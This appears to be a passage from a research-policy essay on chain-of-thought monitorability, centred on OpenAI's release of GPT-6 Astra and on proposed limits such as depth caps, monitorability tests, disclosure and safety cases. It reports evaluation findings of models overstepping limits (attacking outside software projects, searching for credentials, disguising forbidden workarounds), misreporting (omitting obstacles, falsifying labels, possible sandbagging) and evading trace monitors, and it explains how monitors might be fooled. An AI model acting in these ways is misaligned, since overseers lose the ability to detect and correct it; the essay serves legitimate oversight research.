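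The results provide even less evidence about latent architectures. All three models reasoned in text throughout, so the repair could reinforce informative traces they could already write. A model that does its long reasoning in hidden states may have no such traces to reinforce. If it also writes some text, the same training might make the text a better predictor of the answer without making it a record of the reasoning, because a trace that only gave the answer in advance could earn a high reward.

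Looped models write traces, so a developer could try the method on them, though the experiments didn't include one. A developer could also reduce the hidden computation itself. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose teaching a model to stop partway through its layers when the next token is easy to predict, which they expect would lead it to write out more of its reasoning. This might help models with a bounded number of loops, but it assumes that the model can still reason in text. A fully latent model would have to relearn how to do that, and nobody has shown how much of its ability would survive.

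### The value of keeping the choice open

When a choice is hard to reverse and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own. In their 1974 paper *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its costs and benefits will become clearer later. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of waiting option value, or quasi-option value in Arrow and Fisher's version.

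Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep its models' reasoning readable over two periods. Keeping it readable reduces the models' value to the developer by 3 units in each period. Before the second period, there is a 0.3 chance of learning that readability will be worth 20 units in that period. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. For now, assume a developer who gives up readability can't get it back.

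| Plan | Readability proves valuable (0.3) | It proves worthless (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it for both periods | 20 − 6 = 14 | −6 | 0 |
| Keep it now, decide later | 20 − 6 = 14 | −3 | 2.1 |
| Give it up now | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two permanent commitments have the same expected value. Keeping readability for one period and then deciding is worth 2.1 more than either, because it avoids the second loss of 3 in the 70% of cases where readability turns out to have no value. Waiting to decide would add nothing if the developer learned nothing new in the meantime.

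Option value also makes readability worth keeping at a lower probability that it will prove valuable. If *p* is the chance of learning that readability is valuable, committing to keep it for both periods is worth 20*p* − 6, which is positive only when *p* is above 30%. Keeping it now and deciding later is worth 17*p* − 3, which is positive when *p* is above about 18%.

The case for waiting weakens if the developer can restore readability later. Suppose it gives up readability now and, if the news is good, pays *R* to recover a share *f* of the benefit. It still pays the usual 3 in the second period, so the plan is worth

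0.3 × (20*f* − 3 − *R*)

If readability could be fully restored at no cost, giving it up now would be worth 5.1, compared with 2.1 for waiting, so the developer should give it up now. The two options are worth the same if full restoration costs 10, or if restoration is free but recovers only half the benefit. In the compression experiment, the repair recovered more than half of the lost monitorability on only one of three benchmarks. But nobody knows how much of the benefit a given recovery in monitorability score would restore, and latent models have no such score.

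The calculation also assumes the developer will learn as much without readable traces. This is doubtful, since traces are one of the main ways to find out what a model is trying to do. If giving them up halved the chance of learning that readability is valuable, from 0.3 to 0.15, even full restoration would have to cost less than 3 for giving them up now to be better than waiting.

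## OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra with reduced monitorability

In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra, a finished model whose reasoning trace revealed less than its predecessor's. The model still reasons in text that people can mostly follow, but it writes less of it and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI measured the decline in monitorability, published the results and released the model on 3 September.

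### What is known about the architecture

Two days earlier, The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. According to Hashim, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he did not describe the architecture.

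*The Specter Of Neuralese*, an essay from later that month, takes the statement to mean that Astra's loops hide no more reasoning than the same number of ordinary layers would. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, which OpenAI has never confirmed, Astra could have at most 240 between written tokens.

OpenAI has not confirmed reports that Astra uses looping. The system card's description of Astra's training covers data and reinforcement learning but not architecture. OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak has referred to "architecture changes", which Gizmodo took as almost certainly meaning recurrent depth. OpenAI has confirmed that the depth is limited, though outsiders have only Pachocki's word for this. It has also denied that Astra reasons in neuralese.

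The limit doesn't apply to future models. Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the looping and make the trace useless for monitoring, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which relays a TechCrunch report. *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives two reasons this might not happen soon. Extra loops use computation that the model could spend on a longer trace, and nobody yet knows how to train a model to loop until it has solved a problem, because models learn step-by-step reasoning largely from human text. Both reasons depend on current technology, so they offer weaker protection than a commitment would.

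### Results by monitor type

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the company's monitorability tests. GPT-5.6 Sol monitored both models. In these tests, OpenAI did not encourage the models to hide anything.

| Monitor | What it reads besides the task | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| CoT-only | The trace | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for longer traces |
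| Action-only | Tool calls, their results and the final output | Higher |
| Full-context | The trace and the actions | Lower at most output lengths |

The full-context result matters most for the release because OpenAI uses a full-context monitor in its products. Astra's actions became easier to judge, but not by enough to offset the loss of information from its reasoning trace.

Most of the decline in the CoT-only score came from short traces that left out the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also wrote empty or nearly empty traces more often than Sol. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests.

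Comparing traces of equal length helps explain the decline, but it understates how much an overseer loses, because users choose an effort level, not a trace length. Suppose a monitor scores 0.6 on 500-token traces and 0.9 on 2,000-token traces, whichever model wrote them. If Sol writes 2,000 tokens at medium effort and Astra writes 500, the monitor's score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 even though the models are equally monitorable at equal lengths. OpenAI found that Astra's traces at medium effort were much shorter than Sol's, and that Astra scored lower on almost every test at that setting.

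Longer traces did not close the gap on two tests, one involving destructive actions and the other involving health questions in which the patient offered an opinion. The material OpenAI added to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces seemed independent of that material, much like those in Qwen3-8B's traces in the thyroid experiment. On a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary restructuring, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI considers Astra's wording more ambiguous but not necessarily intended to conceal anything.

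Astra's higher action-only score only partly reflects real improvement. Astra improved on two tests, where its final answers mentioned the influence of the added material more often. On another, it scored higher because it hid stolen figures less skilfully than Sol did. OpenAI traced two other apparent improvements to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

When OpenAI encouraged the models to evade monitoring, Astra escaped detection more often than Sol, especially when monitors read only the reasoning trace. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch covert underperformance.

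### Control over the trace and reasoning without one

Astra's CoT controllability was far higher than that of earlier models. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction about its trace 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three question sets and for all eight kinds of instruction that OpenAI reported. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else. Astra filled its trace with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly.

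Six months earlier, OpenAI had treated low controllability as reassuring. GPT-5.4 Thinking had controlled only 0.3% of its 10,000-character traces, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Longer traces are harder to control, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's. But the UK AI Security Institute's test also showed a large increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra.

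The institute also estimated how much mathematics Astra can do without a written chain of thought (CoT). Astra's no-CoT time horizon on competition problems was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute had little time for testing, and it warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training and remembered the answers, which would have inflated the estimate.

If the estimate is right, the horizon grew 8.6-fold, or about three doublings. Earlier studies put the doubling time at nine months to a year, so this growth would normally take two to three years. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without a reasoning trace, including some that require an immediate number and leave nowhere else to write out the reasoning. This supports the institute's finding that the horizon grew, but not its estimate of how much. OpenAI has no plans to offer a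 mode without reasoning, so outside researchers can't easily repeat the test.

The institute could generally follow Astra's raw traces. They were more compressed than those of Sol or GPT-5.5 and contained more phrases with no clear meaning, though some of these would probably make sense in context. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning might become less legible later in long tasks.

Customers may have a more immediate problem, because they usually see summaries rather than raw traces. In the institute's long cybersecurity simulations, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. A bank that monitored its agents through summaries could do very little if summaries went missing like this in ordinary use.

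The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra succeeds in doing so, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

### OpenAI's case for release

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, calls alignment the company's main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. If Astra attempts less harm, OpenAI can tolerate a somewhat weaker monitor. Korbak and colleagues allow for this kind of trade if the gain in alignment is large and real.

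The main evidence comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI had both models produce the next step of each task while another model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission or disabling a monitoring system.

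Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. This difference is too large to be due to chance if the flags are independent. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which would indicate a broader misaligned plan. Lower-level flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, though Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

Outside tests also provided some support. In Apollo Research's simulated research task on AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

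OpenAI had already been monitoring all of Astra's tool use inside the company, and with the release it also began monitoring all of the model's tool use for customers, which takes significant computation. The monitor reads both the trace and the actions, so it can still check the actions when the trace is short.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. It asked Astra to do a programming task while secretly solving maths problems that normally took the model 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. Whenever Astra solved one, a full-context monitor looking for irrelevant maths detected the work. OpenAI concludes that the danger is probably mostly limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

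This conclusion is narrower than it seems. A model could write down innocent parts of a harmful plan, such as how a network is organised, and leave out only the intention. Such a trace would contain no code, but writing it would still help the model. The monitor in the maths test also knew what kind of secret task to look for.

OpenAI says that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations.

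Pachocki gives a broader reason for continuing to build such models in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay he published three days after the release. He thinks defence against other AI systems is the strongest argument for training much more capable models quickly, and that there is only a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. This is a good reason to give Astra to people who protect hospitals and power grids, but a weaker reason to release it broadly, since most customers will use it for something else.

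### Objections to the alignment evidence

OpenAI counts misaligned actions with a monitor, so a fall in the monitor's recall would look like an improvement in the model's alignment. This weakens the argument that better alignment makes up for weaker monitoring.

Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe actions in the Codex simulation and raised no false alarms. The 73 flags for Sol would then mean that it took about 81 severe actions, 8 of them undetected. If the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's severe actions, the 34 flags for Astra would imply the following totals.

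| Recall for Astra | Severe actions by Astra | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 4 |
| 81% | 42 | 8 |
| 60% | 57 | 23 |
| 42% | 81 | 47 |

Recall would have to fall by more than half before the whole improvement disappeared. That is unlikely for actions such as deleting cloud data, which leave clear evidence in the tool calls. But if recall fell below about 81%, Astra would have taken more undetected severe actions than Sol, even though it took fewer in total. OpenAI doesn't report the monitor's recall on these tasks for either model, so nobody outside the company can tell which row is closest to the actual figures.

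Evidence of Astra's test awareness depends even more on the trace. OpenAI found written signs of this awareness in 9.6% of Astra's simulated tasks and 2.8% of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. But this excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its awareness, and Astra writes down less than Sol does.

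In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to state more prominently that it measures only the awareness that models put into words, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

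However, Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects when the UK AI Security Institute gave it hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. For example, it tried to get malicious code accepted under a false identity. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

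Clearer instructions made this behaviour much less common. In results the institute gave OpenAI for the system card, it appeared in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use.

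The institute's result and the Codex simulation are compatible, since Astra may keep to its limits better than Sol in ordinary programming but worse in difficult cybersecurity work with vague instructions. OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating, Critical, for cybersecurity. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. An average over office programming tasks is poor evidence of how Astra will behave in cybersecurity work.

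### The unspecified limit and the precedent

Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how it might define its limit on further degradation. The limit could be 80% or 20% recall on severe sabotage, and it could apply to the reasoning trace alone or to all monitoring combined. The exception for new ways to demonstrate alignment is just as undefined. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a later model has crossed the limit, and OpenAI's staff would find it easier to change a limit that nobody had written down.

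The release may also encourage other companies to accept similar losses of monitorability. Mynet reports, relying indirectly on The Information, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed recurrent depth. Pachocki said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models that nobody can monitor. A rival that believes Astra reasons in neuralese might adopt a design far more opaque than OpenAI's to catch up.

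More openness about the architecture would have reduced that risk. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 position paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report changes of this kind. OpenAI did report the loss of monitorability, in far more detail than the paper required. But the public learned about the looping from a leak, and about its approximate extent from Pachocki's reply.

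### Capability or architecture as the cause

OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning traces by grading them, and quite confident that architecture does not explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rises with the ability to work without a trace. Korbak went further and attributed the overall fall in monitorability to greater intelligence.

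Pachocki calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment generalises, and writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes. First, better pretraining lets models do more without writing out their reasoning. Second, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. This last cause concerns how developers train and use models, so it fits neither side of the dispute neatly.

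The controllability figures give OpenAI some support. The odds that a model will follow an instruction about its trace rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. If OpenAI introduced looping with Astra, as the reports suggest, looping can't explain the increase from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol.

The evidence on pretraining also fits, though less well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on better text predictors can reliably do more without a chain of thought. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's published figures for perplexity, a measure of text prediction, changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact,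 and OpenAI admits that it used little test data. But the improvement began with GPT-5.3, and Sol, which came later, still had a no-CoT horizon of only 3.6 minutes. Better prediction would therefore have to explain most of a jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes between two neighbouring models, unless contamination or looping accounts for much of it.

Looping is still a plausible contributor, because OpenAI's November study linked some architectural changes to unwritten reasoning. This is compatible with the system card, where OpenAI ruled out architecture only as the cause of greater controllability. Looping could have let Astra do more unwritten reasoning without giving it more control over what it wrote. However, a role for looping is harder to reconcile with Korbak's broader claim.

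Neither explanation accounts for Astra getting better at controlling its traces during reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's March study, this training made models worse at it. OpenAI has since found that both reinforcement learning and data generated by other models can increase control, but it has not said how much each contributed to Astra's. OpenAI could isolate the effect of looping by training two models that differ only in looping and running the same tests on both.

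It would be better for oversight if OpenAI turned out to be wrong and the decline in monitorability came from loops or training data, because a developer can remove the loops or change the data. If the decline comes from better text prediction, every company that builds a more capable model will face it.

Several critics became less alarmed about the architecture after Pachocki's statement. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which had published a scenario in which AI systems start to reason in neuralese in 2027, at first called the report very bad if true. He later called the clarification great news because the increase in opaque serial depth seemed minor. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low but asked whether companies were now in a race to the bottom. Greenblatt had already acknowledged that the looping might be limited, and he mainly feared that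 OpenAI would extend it. The measured loss of monitorability is the same whatever caused it.

### The release judged by stakes, substitutes and reversibility

A serious attack on a well-defended network can do severe damage. Readable traces protect most against this kind of harm because such an attack usually takes a long series of dependent steps. But this protection is shrinking. Earlier trends suggested that, for the next two or three years, models would still need a trace to work out a harmful plan that would take a skilled person 20 minutes. If the institute's estimate is correct and carries over from mathematics to hacking, Astra could already work out such a plan without one.

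Monitoring Astra's actions is a reasonable substitute for part of what its reasoning trace used to provide. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions can usually be detected without the trace, and OpenAI now monitors every task in which Astra uses tools. The trace's reduced readability therefore matters little to a company worried about an agent deleting its files.

Readable reasoning has no comparable substitute for detecting deliberate underperformance or unspoken awareness of a test. This weakness affects the release decision because OpenAI rated Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement based partly on tests that a model could deliberately fail. There is no evidence that Astra did so, but OpenAI probably would not have noticed if it had. The company is looking into monitors that read hidden states, which would be more useful before a release than after it.

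OpenAI could also have recovered some monitorability by requiring Astra to write a minimum amount of reasoning before using a risky tool, since much of the gap closed when traces were longer. This would have used more computation and slowed answers. It would not have helped where the trace was misleading at any length, and Astra might have padded its reasoning to reach the minimum. It would still have been easier to try than retraining the model.

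Astra's design is the least worrying part of the release in terms of reversibility. The model still does its long reasoning in text, and its reported looping is bounded, so OpenAI has not committed itself to latent reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that the extra training it tested made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning traces of models that had not been deliberately degraded. Astra is more like those models than the degraded ones, though nobody has shown that the method works on a frontier system.

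The harms are much harder to undo. If Astra broke into another company's network, OpenAI could switch the model off but could not take back stolen data. The release also becomes harder to reverse as more products depend on it. By 29 September, less than four weeks after launch, OpenAI had added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the system card. Agents that run continuously produce more reasoning than people can check, and their users will notice if OpenAI withdraws them.

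By these criteria, OpenAI had a fair case for releasing Astra for ordinary work under full-context monitoring. The case was much weaker for uses in which safety depends on knowing why the model did something, such as testing its dangerous capabilities or letting it do AI safety research. A narrower release for those uses would have somewhat slowed OpenAI and reduced its revenue, but it would have given the company time to find out why the traces had become less informative.

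OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes its system card, the new model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports to users. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement. Monitors that read both the trace and the actions could still catch the sabotage and escape attempts that OpenAI tested. OpenAI may well have judged this further loss of monitorability to be within its limit, but it has published no number that others could check this against.

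## Fixed limits, case-by-case weighing and disclosure

OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring degrade beyond a limit, but it hasn't told anyone where the limit is. Others have proposed rules that would leave less to a developer's judgement, or at least let outsiders see how the developer used it.

Some researchers want to ban or cap architectures that allow long hidden reasoning. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger instead proposes a minimum for measured monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to weigh monitorability against other considerations. Redwood Research asks for disclosure but not a fixed limit in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposes that developers justify each major training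 run in writing before it continues.

| Rule | When it applies | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or cap on architecture | Before training | Anyone with enough information about the design |
| Minimum monitorability score | After training, before use | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model |
| Weighing, all else equal | At every design decision | The developer |
| Disclosure without a limit | On a schedule, such as every six months | Third-party reviewers |
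| Safety case | Before a training run starts or continues | The developer's senior managers |

### Hubinger's proposal and the replies

Companies argue in risk reports that their models are safe to use. Hubinger thinks these reports depend above all on the claim that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without auditors or monitors catching them. That claim depends heavily on readable traces. He therefore thinks latent reasoning and training on traces are bad almost entirely because they might help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of either practice mostly argue that it won't weaken oversight, and he replies that if they are right, they should be able to show it in a test.

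Under Hubinger's rule, a company could use a model internally only if the model couldn't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. To test this, researchers would give the model an ordinary task and a secret one, and push it to do as well as it can at both. The test would measure whether the model could evade the monitor, even if it wouldn't choose to. The monitor would be about as capable as the model and could use any interpretability tool that the company uses in practice. If the model got past the monitor, the company could improve the monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to read.

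This rule treats every cause of lost monitorability alike, whether it is looping, compressed traces or better text prediction. But it requires a lot of testing. Suppose the limit is one undetected success in 1,000 attempts. If a model fails 100 independent attempts in a row, its true success rate could still be about 3%. The company would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes to be reasonably confident that the model meets the limit.

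Hubinger thinks the hardest part of the test is deciding how strongly to push the model to evade the monitor. A company could train the model directly to do this, but he expects that to become too strict a test in the long run. He would rather the test apply the same pressure as real training does. A company that wanted to pass could easily underestimate that pressure.

The longest reply in the exchange favours a commitment not to train latent-reasoning models at all. Its author expects companies to fight internally over the test's methods, each time after staff have spent months on a model they want to ship. Returning to an older architecture means paying for the training again, so the company would probably try a cheaper repair and then argue about whether it had worked. The author also points out that such tests cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look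 for, whereas a trace can reveal others. The author would combine the two commitments.

Another participant answered that it would be easier to get a company to drop a new architecture once there was clear evidence of harm. The objection was that the evidence might come too late, because the new design might at first change only how fast unwritten reasoning improves. Suppose two designs start with a no-CoT time horizon of 30 minutes. The horizon doubles every year with the standard design and every eight months with the new latent one. After four months the horizons are about 38 and 42 minutes, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After two years they are 120 and 240 minutes, and by then the company may have built several generations of products on the latent design.

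Other participants disagreed about what a rule can define. One thought that terms such as "neuralese" were too vague for binding rules and liked Hubinger's test because it would cap any kind of scaling that makes models harder to monitor. Another replied that architectures with no fixed limit on hidden steps can be defined precisely in mathematical terms, so banning them is feasible. This participant thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that such architectures would become a problem, but that the danger could then grow quickly. Someone else questioned Hubinger's starting point, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently failed to catch serious misbehaviour by their own models.

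OpenAI's release of Astra supports the argument about timing, because the company found a clear loss of monitorability in the finished model and released it anyway. But Astra still reasons in text, so a ban on latent reasoning would not have stopped the release. Only a rule about measured monitorability or a fairly tight cap on looping could have stopped it.

### Where to set a cap on hidden depth

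A cap could use NLS depth, the version of opaque serial depth that developers can work out before training. Redwood Research finds that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. If the cap were 34,000, a latent model with a depth of 10,000 per pass would exceed it on the fourth hidden step and reach 10 million after 1,000 steps. Raising the cap to 100,000 would make little difference for such a model.

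The exact figure matters much more for looped models, which can be slightly to enormously deeper than ordinary ones. Redwood Research thinks Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models. If those models had a depth of 12,000, Astra would stay within the cap at twice their depth but exceed it at three times.

A cap also needs an agreed method of counting. Google DeepMind researchers calculated an upper bound of 21,235 on the depth of the open model Gemma 4 26B, which is higher than any depth Redwood Research finds for open models of this kind. Under a cap of 20,000, the same model could pass or fail depending on who did the calculation. Redwood Research suggests reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, using the same method for both, so that most differences in method would cancel out.

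Some of the measure's faults would remain. The open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because some of its computations take many steps but do very little work, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its own definition. The measure also doesn't capture the change when deeply recurrent models switch from communicating in text to exchanging hidden states. A shallow model trained on the output of a deep one might inherit dangerous skills, such as hiding messages in its trace. A developer could therefore keep all its products under the cap while training them with a much deeper model, so Redwood Research wants companies to disclose any such use of deep models. It recommends that they track and report depth, but doesn't propose a cap.

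### Weighing all else equal

In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability results and use them to guide choices of algorithm, data and architecture. "All else equal", it also prefers architectures that need a trace and advises against training traces to "look nice", but it says that other considerations, such as the possible benefits of process supervision, may override both.

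This flexibility suits a subject in which researchers still disagree about basic facts. But all else is rarely equal when a company considers a new architecture, because the company expects a gain from it. The forum doesn't say how large a gain would justify a given loss of readability. Although OpenAI belongs to the forum, an outsider couldn't tell from the brief whether the release of Astra followed the advice.

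Companies can also break an informal norm by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded traces. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic made the same mistake in models including Mythos and Opus 4.6. Both companies knew why this was risky, but a technical barrier would have protected the traces better than good intentions did. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI now recommends a barrier that prevents automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning.

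### Disclosure without a limit

Redwood Research wants companies to disclose information about every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes that a company doesn't plan to sell, because an architecture is easiest to abandon early. Each company would publish the depth of these models, its evidence about their monitorability, and its policy for trading monitorability against performance. It would also disclose roughly how much it invests in architectures that could hide more reasoning, for example as a share of its research computing.

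Outside reviewers could verify the depth figures without seeing the designs. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. To verify claims about monitorability, they would need the unredacted results and a chance to run their own tests. Redwood Research sketches tests in which a model tries to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. The model first gets a simple instruction to avoid detection, then a prompt researchers have optimised for that purpose, and finally some training in evasion, partly in case it has been deliberately underperforming.

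Another of the proposed measurements could help explain declines like Astra's. A company would compare a new method's effect on performance without a reasoning trace to its effect on overall performance. Suppose earlier models gained one point on a no-CoT index for every two points overall. If a looped model gains four points on that index and only two overall, looping probably helps hidden reasoning in particular. If it gains one point on the index and two overall, the gain on the index more likely comes from greater general ability.

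Davies and Bearman ask for less information about architecture and more about traces. They want companies to give third parties access to traces and to publish four indicators. Two of these, naturalness and faithfulness, describe the trace itself, and the other two cover how well monitors detect misbehaviour and how much the trace helps them. In their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company had reported all four indicators, but each had been reported by at least one company. A company can't easily claim that an indicator is impractical to publish when a rival has published it. For now, though, companies can leave out any indicator that has got worse.

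The main weakness of disclosure is that a company can publish bad results and carry on, as OpenAI did with Astra. A regular schedule may also be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within months of each other, so a six-monthly report could come out after the decisions on both had been made. Redwood Research suggests an extra review whenever a new method significantly increases depth, which would partly address this.

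Even so, verified depth figures could weaken a race by correcting false beliefs about rivals' designs. They would also give governments or companies the data they would need to set a limit later.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case requires the team that wants to train a model to argue that doing so is safe, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

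卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A second person looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alarm during training, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also has to prepare a plan for pausing every related run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case.

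OpenAI had already delayed training in this way before it published the guidelines. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases and evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

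Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, the company that wants the model. OpenAI also gives its internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, access to the safety cases, but not a vote. When OpenAI calls for a training monitor with high recall, its own reviewers decide what level of recall is sufficient.

A safety case for reinforcement learning also comes too late to influence the architecture cheaply, because the developer has already chosen the design and paid for pretraining. The Indian Express adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before each later stage, but it could catch an unsuitable architecture more cheaply if it also required a safety case before pretraining.

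*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes a kind of safety case that has to show, among other things, that the model isn't dangerous when it works without a reasoning trace. If the estimate of Astra's no-CoT time horizon is right, OpenAI will also find this harder to show for Astra than for Sol, and a better trace monitor wouldn't help.

### When a fixed limit is better than discretion

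Competition is the strongest reason for a fixed limit. In the earlier example of five developers, each gained $7 million a year by moving to opaque reasoning, whatever the others did. An agreement changes that calculation only if

*chance of discovery* × *penalty* > *gain from breaking the agreement*

The penalty has to exceed $35 million if the chance of discovery is 20%, but about $8 million is enough if the chance is 90%. Inspectors can check compliance with a limit on depth, but they would struggle to prove that a company had failed to weigh monitorability carefully. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building verification methods now, however much it turns out to cost to keep models monitorable.

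A minimum score also stops gradual erosion, because the total of many small losses eventually blocks the next change.

The case-by-case approach is supported by the fact that the available measures are weak, so a depth cap could exclude a fairly readable model such as DiffusionGemma. A strict ban on grading traces could also rule out useful process supervision, and a limit that makes sense today could become unnecessary if interpretability tools improve.

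A well-written rule can deal with some of this. Hubinger's test adapts as tools improve, because the monitor may use any tool the company uses. A depth cap could exempt a developer who shows with a small prototype that the hidden states are readable. Redwood Research already wants companies to say in advance what evidence would convince them that a suspect architecture doesn't reduce monitorability. Companies that set this standard before they have a model to sell will find it harder to lower it later.

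The objections to fixed limits are therefore most convincing for changes close to current practice, such as a few extra loops, where a measurement error could decide whether a model exceeds the limit. They are much less convincing for a model that takes a thousand hidden steps, because it would far exceed any plausible cap even if the count were off.

### What the law requires

Few legal rules directly address readable reasoning. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover models that fall under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU AI Act. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal models that might circumvent oversight. A serious loss of monitorability would be relevant to the risk of circumventing oversight, but this falls far short of a duty to keep reasoning traces readable.

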